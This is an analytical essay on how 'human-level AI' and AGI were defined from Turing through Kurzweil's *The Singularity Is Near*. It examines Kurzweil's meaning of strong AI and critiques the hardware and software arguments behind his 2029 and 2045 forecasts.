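# Kurzweil's human-level AI and the changing meaning of artificial general intelligence

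## What did "as intelligent as a person" mean before Kurzweil's book?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, as people do, instead of one job. Researchers, company leaders and politicians all use the term, but they disagree about how wide the range has to be, how well the machine has to perform, and which people it has to match. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made one of the best-known forecasts of when machines would reach human-level intelligence, which he put at around 2029. He called the result "strong AI", a phrase philosophers already used for something else.

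By the time Kurzweil's book appeared, people had been predicting for about half a century that machines would become as intelligent as a person. They seldom said which person they meant or what the machines would be intelligent at, and much of today's argument about AGI stems from that omission.

### Turing's conversation test

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He argued that answering the question by how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the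 interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the contest is between a machine and a human. People now call this game the Turing test.

Turing's test is conducted by typing, so the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice. The interrogator may raise any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess endgame and a sum. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. The test therefore covers a wide range of abilities, but only those that can be shown in writing, because the interrogator cannot ask for a practical demonstration.

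Turing's paper omits much of what one would need to run the test. It doesn't specify the length of the conversation, the number or kind of judges, or the pass mark. The figures that people quote as his rules come from his forecast that in about fifty years, or around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. He never wrote that a machine that managed this would count as thinking.

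The original party game, played with a man and a woman, is the nearest thing to a scoring rule. In his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), the philosopher Jack Copeland takes that game as the standard for judging the machine, which does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. On that reading, nobody can know the pass mark without also running the man-and-woman game, presumably with the same judges.

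Copeland also insists that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking, not a definition, and Turing's text supports him. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would fail the test, so passing might be good evidence of thought, but failing wouldn't show that a machine can't think. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, which nobody would call thinking. Copeland answers that no real computer could hold such a table or search it in time, so the objection works only against someone who wants the test to be true by definition. That seems right as a defence of Turing, but it means that the value of a pass as evidence depends partly on what kinds of machine are feasible, which a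 judge can't learn from the conversation.

### Three early promises, and who made them

Turing had predicted when machines would play the imitation game well. People usually cite three American texts from the next twenty years as bolder promises of a machine that could do everything, but none of them quite fits that description.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, asked for support for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy and his colleagues started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person, but they expected the summer's work to produce "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines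 to use language or form concepts. They thought the main obstacle was less the speed and memory of computers than people's inability to write programs that made full use of them.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, did give a date, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line is usually cited to his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*. But Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original publications for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and dated the line to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

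Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. In economics, comparative advantage means that who does a job depends on relative skill. The economist Richard Langlois (2002) quotes Simon's example in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. If computers are a thousand times faster than book-keepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer book-keepers and more stenographers.

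In that example, though, the computer is better at both jobs. Simon's caveat limits how much work machines would take over, but it doesn't change the claim about what they could do. Langlois quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". Still, Simon probably used "any work" loosely. The stronger evidence for this is his remark, in the same paper, that engineers were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving, which he expected within a decade.

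The third promise is credited to Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, but he may never have made it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke, play office politics and get into fights, and a few months later it would be a genius.

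Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, whose article describes a demonstration in detail. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot as nearly ready to roam the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These problems make the article poor evidence for an exact quotation, though Minsky may still have said something similar, and Muehlhauser had no copy of the rebuttal to check.

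Minsky's signed statements are safer evidence. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain beyond them. These forecasts are also bold, but he allowed much more time and did not mention the average human being.

Not everyone in the field expected success soon. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent expected computers with intelligence "at the adult human level" within twenty years, 32 per cent expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer.

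### The turn to single tasks, and a new label

Some of the early optimism rested, by one account that Muehlhauser quotes, on the first AI researchers' belief that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They thought chess was as good a place as any to find these principles, and that whoever solved chess could achieve the rest with little extra work. But programs that did well on carefully simplified problems failed on larger and messier ones, and governments cut funding. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects after a 1966 committee report found no machine translation of general scientific text, and none in prospect. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. According to one colleague, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully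 intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 he was telling a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years".

Researchers turned to the easier task of building expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's decisions in one restricted field. One called R1 configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Stanford robot project, later dated the switch from general problem solvers to expert programs to the 1970s and said one reason was that building general systems was "very hard". Money must have been another reason. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and nearly all of that money went to what people now call narrow AI, systems that do only one specific job, at human level or better.

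Once "AI" in practice meant programs for configuring orders, anyone who still wanted to pursue the original goal needed another name for it. Several of the founders settled on "human-level AI", which didn't specify a method. McCarthy used the label in lecture slides defending his own approach, which was to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. He allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might also reach human-level performance, but without its builders understanding how.

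It also called for a way of telling when one had arrived, and by 2005 many researchers no longer trusted the Turing test for that. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, listed the usual complaints that the test was too concerned with outward behaviour, too dependent on language and too detached from the physical world. The same year, in a paper quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test", which a program passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. One could then measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of those jobs that machines can do.

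Unlike Turing's test, this measure gives a percentage, so a machine can be a third of the way there. It also counts physical abilities, which Turing's test left out. The sample occupations in slides that Nilsson used for a 2008 lecture include housekeeping cleaner as well as financial examiner and computer programmer. Employers already have some idea of what acceptable work looks like in each of these jobs, while no one has a similar standard for five minutes of conversation.

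The share measured by the employment test depends on whether it counts occupations or workers. The list of jobs that people "ordinarily" do also changes as machines take over some of them, so a fixed percentage would mean different things in different decades. And if Simon was right about comparative advantage, people will keep holding jobs that machines could do, so employment figures alone would understate what machines can do.

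Nilsson's test and Turing's both judge a machine by what it does. The philosopher John Searle coined the phrase "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine has a mind. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) defines strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. It distinguishes this from "weak" AI, the more modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. To attack strong AI, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know, and a book of rules in English for matching one set of symbols to another. By following the rules, he could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. If he was right, a machine could pass every test of performance and strong AI would still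 be false. Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to describe capability, so a machine could meet his standard without the understanding that Searle's definition requires.

### How many tasks, and compared with whom?

Apart from the question of minds, "as intelligent as a person" combines two things that vary separately. Generality is the number of different kinds of task a system can handle, and performance level is how well it does each one. R1 did valuable specialist work but had almost no generality, while a seven-year-old can handle many kinds of task but would be hopeless at configuring computers. The chess theory effectively assumed that high enough performance on one hard task would lead to generality, and the history of expert systems is fairly strong evidence against that.

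Performance level has to be measured against some person or group, and early writers differed most on which one. Minsky, as Darrach reported him, used "an average human being", and the 1972 survey used an adult. The employment test compares the machine with whoever normally holds the job, which for most skilled work means someone trained. The British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, set the highest standard in 1965 with an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass "any man however clever". A machine could meet the first of these standards many years before it met the last, so a forecaster who never said which one he meant could be early, late or exactly right about the same machine. Any later definition of human-level AI or AGI therefore has to specify how many kinds of task the machine must do, and how well compared with whom.

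## What did Kurzweil mean by human-level intelligence in 2005?

In chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil specified how many kinds of task "strong AI" must handle, but he used two standards for how capable it must be. Sometimes the term means a machine about as capable as an ordinary educated person, and sometimes one that exceeds human intelligence altogether. He thought the difference would not matter for long, because a machine that reached the lower standard would inevitably go on to reach the higher one.

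### Narrow AI, and two meanings of "strong"

In the questions and answers that accompany the book, Kurzweil used "narrow AI" in its ordinary sense. His examples included programs that route emails and phone calls, read electrocardiograms about as accurately as doctors, land aircraft and make investment decisions. He was replying to the charge that AI had failed after the boom and bust of the 1980s, and he claimed that modern civilisation would come to a halt if all these programs stopped at once.

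Chapter 5 defines strong AI by its level, as artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil (2006) used the same definition in *Reinventing humanity*, an article for *The Futurist* magazine. In the questions and answers, however, strong AI is artificial intelligence "at the human level". A definition based on generality would contrast more directly with narrow AI, because narrow programs already perform as well as people at their own tasks but cannot do many kinds of thing.

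Kurzweil's definition of strong AI affects how his dates should be read. In the *Futurist* article he expected strong AI in 2029, but he expected AI to begin to "upstage" human intelligence only at the end of the 2030s. If strong AI exceeds human thinking by definition, it can't arrive ten years before machines start to outdo people. The dates are consistent if the 2029 machine only matches a person. They might also be consistent if "upstage" compares all machines with all people, since one machine could beat one person long before machines did most of the world's thinking. Kurzweil probably had something like this in mind, but a reader who takes his definition at face value will misunderstand his forecast for 2029.

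Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is that a computer will pass the Turing test. He took a pass to indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", and in chapter 5 he compared it to matching an average educated person. That standard is slightly higher than the "average human being" in the *Life* article about Minsky and, for skilled work, well below that of Nilsson's employment test.

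The word "biological" also matters, because Kurzweil expected people to add machine intelligence to their own brains, using blood-cell-sized robots, until the nonbiological part did most of their thinking. He regarded future machines as human too, because they would come out of human civilisation. So when he wrote that machines would exceed human intelligence, he was comparing them with people who had no such additions. People who had them would be on the machines' side of the comparison, or at least somewhere in between.

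### Why language was the deciding skill

Kurzweil liked the Turing test because it relied heavily on language, which many researchers by 2005 considered a flaw. He told Thompson (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, that it was a valid test of the full range of human intelligence and that no simple language-processing trick would let a machine pass it.

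Chapter 5 describes a cartoon in which a man representing the human race puts up signs naming things only people can do. On the floor are the signs he has had to take down, for tasks such as playing master-level chess and diagnosing electrocardiograms. The signs still on the wall are for having common sense, reviewing a film, holding a press conference, translating speech, cleaning a house and driving a car. Kurzweil considered the three that involve language the hardest. When those signs came down, he wrote, machines would be at the level of the Turing test and the era of strong AI would have begun.

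It is easy to see why he picked these tasks. Reviewing a film requires following a plot, guessing at the characters' motives and forming an opinion of the result. At a press conference, the speaker has to work out what each questioner is after while keeping a consistent story. Kurzweil also had a more theoretical reason. In July 2006 he presented the chapter's argument to a meeting of AI researchers, where, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he called language an ideal laboratory for studying hierarchical, symbolic and recursive thinking. Sentences contain phrases that contain further phrases, much as a plan contains smaller plans, so a machine that can really handle language ought to be able to handle planning.

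He also counted a command of human emotion as part of human-level language. In a 2006 debate at MIT with the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, Kurzweil argued that a machine that was merely very good at proving theorems and picking stocks would fail the Turing test because it would lack this command of emotion, which he called the "cutting edge" of human intelligence. In his view, being funny or expressing a loving sentiment is the most intelligent thing people do, and the video-game characters of the time did not do it convincingly.

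All this makes the concept much broader than "a program that can chat", but it still relies on one skill to stand for all the others, as the early researchers had relied on chess. Language is a far better choice than chess because a judge can bring up any subject in conversation. The inference could still fail in the same way, though, if someone found a method of producing good conversation without the other abilities. Kurzweil was betting that no such method existed. Machines might also master his three language tasks years apart, since an interpreter needs no opinion of the film and a critic may speak only one language.

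Kurzweil knew that machine abilities were uneven. According to Chao and Aggarwal, he told the 2006 meeting that children still exceeded machines, and he cited Minsky's remark that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. He also said that AI had developed in the reverse order of a human, solving adult problems first and leaving the difference between a dog and a cat until later. He treated this unevenness as a stage on the way to the full human range of abilities.

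### From matching people to surpassing them

In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, Kurzweil asked why anyone would need more human intelligences when there were already six billion. He answered that a machine with human abilities would also keep its machine abilities.

In the opening chapter and Chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil started from what people did better than the computers of 2005, which was mainly recognising patterns, along with learning from experience and imagining how things might turn out. He expected machines to acquire these strengths by the end of the 2020s, largely from what scientists would learn by reverse-engineering the brain. He then listed the advantages that machines would bring.

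Kurzweil thought the most important advantage of machines was that they can share what they learn. A person who has spent years learning French can't transfer the pattern of brain connections that makes up the skill, and has to teach it slowly through language. A machine can copy what it has learned to another machine at electronic speed. Machines can also remember billions of facts exactly, and their signals travel at least three million times faster than those in a brain. Machines don't tire, and a million of them can pool their memory and computing power and work as one, then separate again. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil added that human pattern recognition evolved for things like faces and speech sounds and does poorly with financial or scientific data, whereas a machine could apply the same methods to any kind of pattern.

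Kurzweil also argued that machines could combine the peak skills of different people. One person may master composing music and another designing transistors, but nobody has the time or the brain capacity to reach the top in every field. Kurzweil himself raised the question of which human to compare machines with, asking whether a human level of composing means Beethoven's or the average person's. He answered that machines would match and then exceed the best human performance in each field. He concluded that once a computer matched the range and subtlety of human intelligence, it would necessarily go far beyond it.

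Part of this argument is very strong. The computers of 2005 were already far ahead of people in memory, speed and ease of copying. If a machine kept those advantages and matched people in everything they still did better, it would be ahead overall. On that reading "necessarily" is fair, because someone would have to slow the machine down and weaken its memory to make it match people exactly.

But a machine with human-level intelligence might well lack an ordinary computer's perfect recall. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, his 2002 reply to the software entrepreneur who had bet against him on the Turing test, Kurzweil insisted that future AI would not work like the computers of the day. It would use massively parallel, self-organising methods like the brain's. Ordinary computers have perfect recall because they store each fact at a fixed address, which brains don't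 do. The machine could still look things up in an ordinary database, but a person with a laptop can do the same more slowly, so the machine's only advantage there would be speed.

Sharing knowledge between machines also has limits. A thousand identical copies of a machine hold no more knowledge than one. To gain from sharing, the machines must first learn different things, and then somebody has to merge what they have learned into one system without degrading any of it. Kurzweil treated such sharing as a built-in property of machines. It may turn out to be easy, but it is an engineering problem, and a machine could have human-level intelligence without being able to do it.

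The biggest difficulty is the word "match". If it means matching the best people in every field, the machine surpasses every individual as soon as it succeeds, since nobody is both Beethoven and a leading transistor designer. But Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is that a machine will pass the Turing test, which he set at the level of an average educated person. A machine at that level would have no exceptional skills to combine. It would be faster than such a person, tire less and be easier to copy, so it could produce enormous amounts of work of average quality. To write better music than Beethoven, it would have to improve further, and the listed advantages of machines make that likely but don't guarantee it. The step from "match" to "surpass" is therefore convincing for breadth and quantity, but much weaker for the quality of the best work.

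In his reply to Kapor, Kurzweil also argued that an AI would have to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass the Turing test, because it would have to invent a human life, and an invented history is harder to defend under questioning than a real one. That may be true of the test, but it makes "average educated person" a misleading description of a machine that passes. The machine's extra ability could, however, be largely skill at lying about its past.

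### A hundred people from a shopping mall

In 1965, I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. Kurzweil accepted this reasoning. He wrote that once machines could do engineering as people do, they would have access to their own source code and could improve it, in a cycle that unaided humans would be unable to follow.

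Kurzweil disagreed about the timing, and in chapter 5 he explained why with a thought experiment. He imagined asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Though reasonably well educated, they wouldn't get far even if someone gave them the design of the brain, and they would probably have trouble building a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not solve the problem straight away. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training, however, could improve a design they had access to. A machine equivalent to a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than people do, would eventually produce a rapid acceleration.

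A machine that has just passed the Turing test is closer in ability to the people in a shopping mall than to the engineers. Kurzweil therefore expected a period of consolidation after 2029, in which machines would improve rapidly while mastering the skills and knowledge they still lacked. The Singularity would follow only in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument with page references, explains that he did not place it in the early 2030s because the events of those years would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By 2045, according to the questions and answers, the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

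The shopping-mall example is one of the best things in the chapter because Kurzweil acknowledges in it that most people are "human-level" but can't do AI research. It distinguishes a machine reaching the ordinary human level from a machine becoming able to improve itself, two events that forecasters often treat as one. It also shows that the choice of reference human matters in practice, since by Kurzweil's own account a machine as capable as a shopper would affect the world very differently from one as capable as an engineer.

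The shopping-mall example is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other claims, however, if it is meant to explain a delay of some fifteen years. People from a shopping mall could become engineers if they studied for, say, ten years. Kurzweil expected that by 2030 a thousand dollars' worth of computing would be about a thousand times as powerful as a human brain. If all that power went into speed, ten years of study would take less than four days, and the first machine to finish could give copies of its knowledge to the rest. He might have answered that engineers also need laboratories, factories and experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. That is a good answer, but it isn't part of the shopping-mall example. The example explains why there should be some delay but not how long it should be, since his date for the Singularity came from estimates of total computing power.

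Kurzweil has since described the role of self-improvement more dramatically. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he expects that taking humans out of the loop of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress". This is consistent with a period of consolidation, since in 2005 he also expected rapid gains after 2029, but it emphasizes the engineers and leaves out the shoppers.

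### Bodies and consciousness

Kurzweil discussed strong AI under the heading of robotics, the third of three revolutions after genetics and nanotechnology. He explained that people usually gave robotics that place because intelligence needs a body to affect the world. But he considered intelligence itself central, since a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to act on the world, including by making itself a body. In *Reinventing humanity* he wrote that by the robotic revolution he meant artificial intelligence in all its variations, not mainly "humanoid-looking droids".

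Kurzweil counted physical skill as part of intelligence. His evidence was that the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons. When Kapor objected that human beings are embodied creatures, Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, in both real and virtual reality. Kapor also argued that most experience does not come from books. Kurzweil took this point more seriously, and answered that embodied machines would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge numbers of human interactions online.

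This leaves a gap in his definition. If physical skill is part of intelligence, a machine needs it to match the full human range, but a typed conversation can't test for it. A machine could pass the Turing test in 2029, and by Kurzweil's reckoning start the era of strong AI, without being able to clean a house. Two of the signs on the cartoonist's wall were for physical tasks, and Kurzweil expected both to come down before the language ones. If he was wrong about that order, a machine would pass his test for human-level intelligence while still lacking a large part of what he counted as intelligence.

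On consciousness, however, Kurzweil deliberately kept his definition separate from his beliefs. At the MIT debate he distinguished two meanings of the word. The first is appearing to be conscious, which a machine must do to pass the Turing test, since judges expect a person to have feelings and to be able to talk about them. The second is having subjective experience, which he thought no scientific instrument could detect. One can imagine a device with a green light that turns on for conscious beings, but its builder would first have to assume some philosophical theory. For example, Searle would check for human neurotransmitters, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett would check whether the system could reflect on itself.

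Gelernter agreed with Kurzweil about the importance of emotion and saw no reason why software shouldn't simulate the whole range of human thought, but he denied that software could be conscious. He argued that a program is a list of instructions that will run on anything, including a human mind. He could carry out the instructions himself, one by one, and could not see how this would create a second consciousness or where it would be. Nobody can run a brain this way, because a brain has no separate layer of instructions to copy.

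Kurzweil recognised this as a version of Searle's Chinese room. He replied that the argument seems convincing because people picture a small, simple program, whereas a system able to answer unexpected questions in Chinese would be immensely complex. He had in mind something like the brain's hundred trillion connections, all working at once, and he believed that consciousness emerges from such complexity whatever the material. The reply weakens Gelernter's intuition, since nobody has ever carried out a program of that size by hand. But it doesn't show that the system would be conscious, and Kurzweil acknowledged that his own view was not a scientific one.

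Neither side's argument about consciousness affects the forecast. Gelernter defined consciousness as private mental states with no visible function or consequence, so by his definition it can't change the result of a test. Kurzweil had already told Kapor that the Turing test is a test of performance and so involves only the "performance aspects" of consciousness. He still thought the question of consciousness mattered, because law and ethics depend heavily on whether a being can suffer, but he didn't make the answer part of what he meant by human-level intelligence.

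### An era that would "creep up on us"

Kurzweil expected the era of strong AI to "creep up on us" rather than arrive on a particular day in 2029, and he expected sceptics to seize on the difference for as long as people outperformed machines at anything. He thought that in one field after another, machine performance would look pathetic for years and then, rather suddenly, daunting, as it had in chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was scornful of chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later.

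He had worked out a scale for something similar in 1990. According to a page headed *Kurzweil Technologies*, he placed the computers of the day at level 1, where expert systems could match people within narrow fields, and expected level 2 around the end of the century. At level 4, the top of the scale, it is well established that computers can pass the Turing test, and "no reasonable person familiar with the field" questions it. Reaching that level therefore requires both that computers can pass the test and that informed people accept that they can, which may not happen in the same year.

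This was a shrewd forecast of how people would argue. If machines gain abilities one at a time, then for a long time one person can truthfully point to everything they do well and another to everything they still get wrong. But the forecast also gave Kurzweil a ready answer to any critic, which was that they were seizing on whatever machines still couldn't do. Some gaps should count against a claim that strong AI has arrived. Kurzweil's own definition requires a machine to match the range of human intelligence as well as its subtlety, so a sceptic can fairly object that ordinary people can do something the machine can't.

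## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029, and does the argument hold?

Kurzweil reached 2029 by estimating when computers would be powerful enough to do what a brain does, and when people would know how to program them to do it. He worked out the hardware estimate in detail and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's power by about 2020. He then allowed roughly another decade for the software. The software estimate therefore determines the date, and it is much weaker than the hardware estimate.

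The argument in *The Singularity Is Near* has four steps:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. Doing what a human brain does takes about 10¹⁶ computations per second (cps), or ten million billion, and $1,000 will buy that much by around 2020.
3. Brain scanning and modelling are also improving exponentially, and will supply the software of human intelligence during the 2020s.
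4. With both the hardware and the software, a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explained the growth of computing with what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the products of the last to create the next, and that technology continues the process by faster means. In 2005 he estimated that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. He thought the doubling time was also getting shorter, because cheaper technology attracts more spending on research. Computing had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in revenue.

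Exponential growth usually runs into a limit, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil discussed that example and accepted that every kind of hardware has its limits. But engineers had always moved on to another kind, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. These four changes are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but not that it will come on his schedule.

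He also charted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, which fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised this chart, citing a version in which Kevin Drum had extended the line. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart shows only that change has sped up. He wrote that one can extend a trend only when time is on a linear scale and the technologies needed to sustain the growth are available. The milestones therefore play no part in the 2029 date. They would be weak evidence for it anyway, because people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will bunch up towards the present.

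### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from regions of the nervous system that engineers had imitated. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and movement ten million times a second. Reproducing each detection takes about a hundred computer instructions, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of retina, so scaling by weight gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

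Lloyd Watts, who built computer models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions involved contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand again gives 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had used about 10⁸ cps to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, or 10,000 cps per neuron. At that rate, simulating the brain's estimated 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side.

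These figures are for reproducing what a region does. Simulating every neuron in detail would take more computation, about 10¹⁹ cps by Kurzweil's estimate. He counted about 10¹⁴ connections, each able to act some two hundred times a second, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ signals a second, and he allowed a thousand calculations per signal. He thought that level of detail might be necessary for copying a particular person's mind, but not for matching human intelligence.

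Kurzweil took the agreement between his estimates as a sign that they were about right. But they all start from brain regions that handle sight, hearing or movement, and they assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size. If the regions that handle language and reasoning work differently, the estimates could all be wrong. They also count only the computing needed to run a brain-like program. Training one, which is how companies now build AI, takes far more.

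Kurzweil had a good answer to doubts about his estimate of the computing the brain needs: even large errors hardly change the date. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and a billionfold error would delay it by about twenty-one years. These delays are short because he assumed that growth would keep speeding up. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so at a steady rate the delay would be ten years with one doubling a year, or fifteen with one every eighteen months. Even fifteen years is a small delay for an error that large, and this tolerance for error is the best feature of the hardware argument.

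### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil dated the Singularity by comparing the computing power the world would build each year with the power of all living human brains. He estimated each brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) and rounded the population up to ten billion, for a total of 10²⁶ cps. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, ten times as much as in 2005 and enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each.

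| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Purchases of $1,000 per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing per year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

The multiplication is correct, but some of the inputs are inconsistent. Kurzweil thought that with special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet, $1,000 would probably buy 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s. The yearly total would then be 10²⁹ cps, a thousand times the power of all human brains, yet he described the whole range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ as roughly equal to that power. His statement that $1,000 of computing would match a thousand brains by 2030 also depends on these gains, because the 10¹⁷ cps expected without them equals only ten brains.

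The implied growth rates are uneven too. He projected that an ordinary personal computer would go from just over 10⁹ cps in 2005 to 10¹⁶ in 2025, which requires a doubling about every ten months. The next tenfold gain takes until the early 2030s, at about one doubling every two years. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 then requires a doubling about every five months. The figure for the early 2030s may simply be cautious, but the 2045 date depends on growth actually accelerating.

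AI Impacts questions Kurzweil's reason for passing over the first date, which was that the change would not yet be profound enough. A billion times all human intelligence might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but the calculation doesn't explain why it wouldn't happen sooner. This objection seems right, because a world that adds another humanity's worth of computing every year would already be very strange. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of machines with all existing brains, when he should count all the machines in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

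In October 2024 an interviewer asked Kurzweil why the Singularity would take until 2045 if human-level AI arrived in 2029, and his explanation differed from the one in his 2005 book. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection of his talks and interviews, he said that machines equivalent to more humans would amplify people, but that the Singularity would come only when people merged with AI and expanded their own intelligence a millionfold. In the 2005 book the multiple was a billion, and it compared new machines with the whole of humanity. Kurzweil has kept the date but changed the quantity behind it, which suggests that 2045 depends less on the arithmetic than the 2005 book implies.

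### Would neuroscience supply the software?

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region does its job and writing programs that do the same. In 2005 he said researchers had modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to understand the rest in detail within two decades. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of results were growing as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data.

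In the book's opening chapter, Kurzweil expects effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, but in chapter 3 he expects the software about a decade after the hardware, or around 2030. Neither date comes from a calculation like the one for computing power. AI Impacts identifies this as a gap in the argument, because Kurzweil suggests that software will develop quickly in some sense but never measures its progress in years or against the progress of hardware. Doubling a scanner's resolution gives scientists more data, but nobody had shown that it doubles their understanding.

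Kurzweil did argue from the size of the human genome that the job was manageable. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, less than Microsoft Word. Only a little over half of that describes the brain. An adult brain holds about a billion times more information than the genome, but Kurzweil attributed the difference to learning and repeated patterns. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the body repeats that wiring billions of times.

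The biologist PZ Myers disputed this in 2010. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Myers and Kurzweil agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone and that one has to examine the brain itself, but they disagreed about how much the genome reveals about the brain's complexity. It probably reveals less than Kurzweil wanted. A bread recipe can be short because it omits the chemistry of yeast, and a genome similarly leaves a great deal to the chemistry of cells. Kurzweil allowed for some of the cell's machinery and judged that it would not change the order of magnitude. But a short description can still produce something that takes a very long time to understand.

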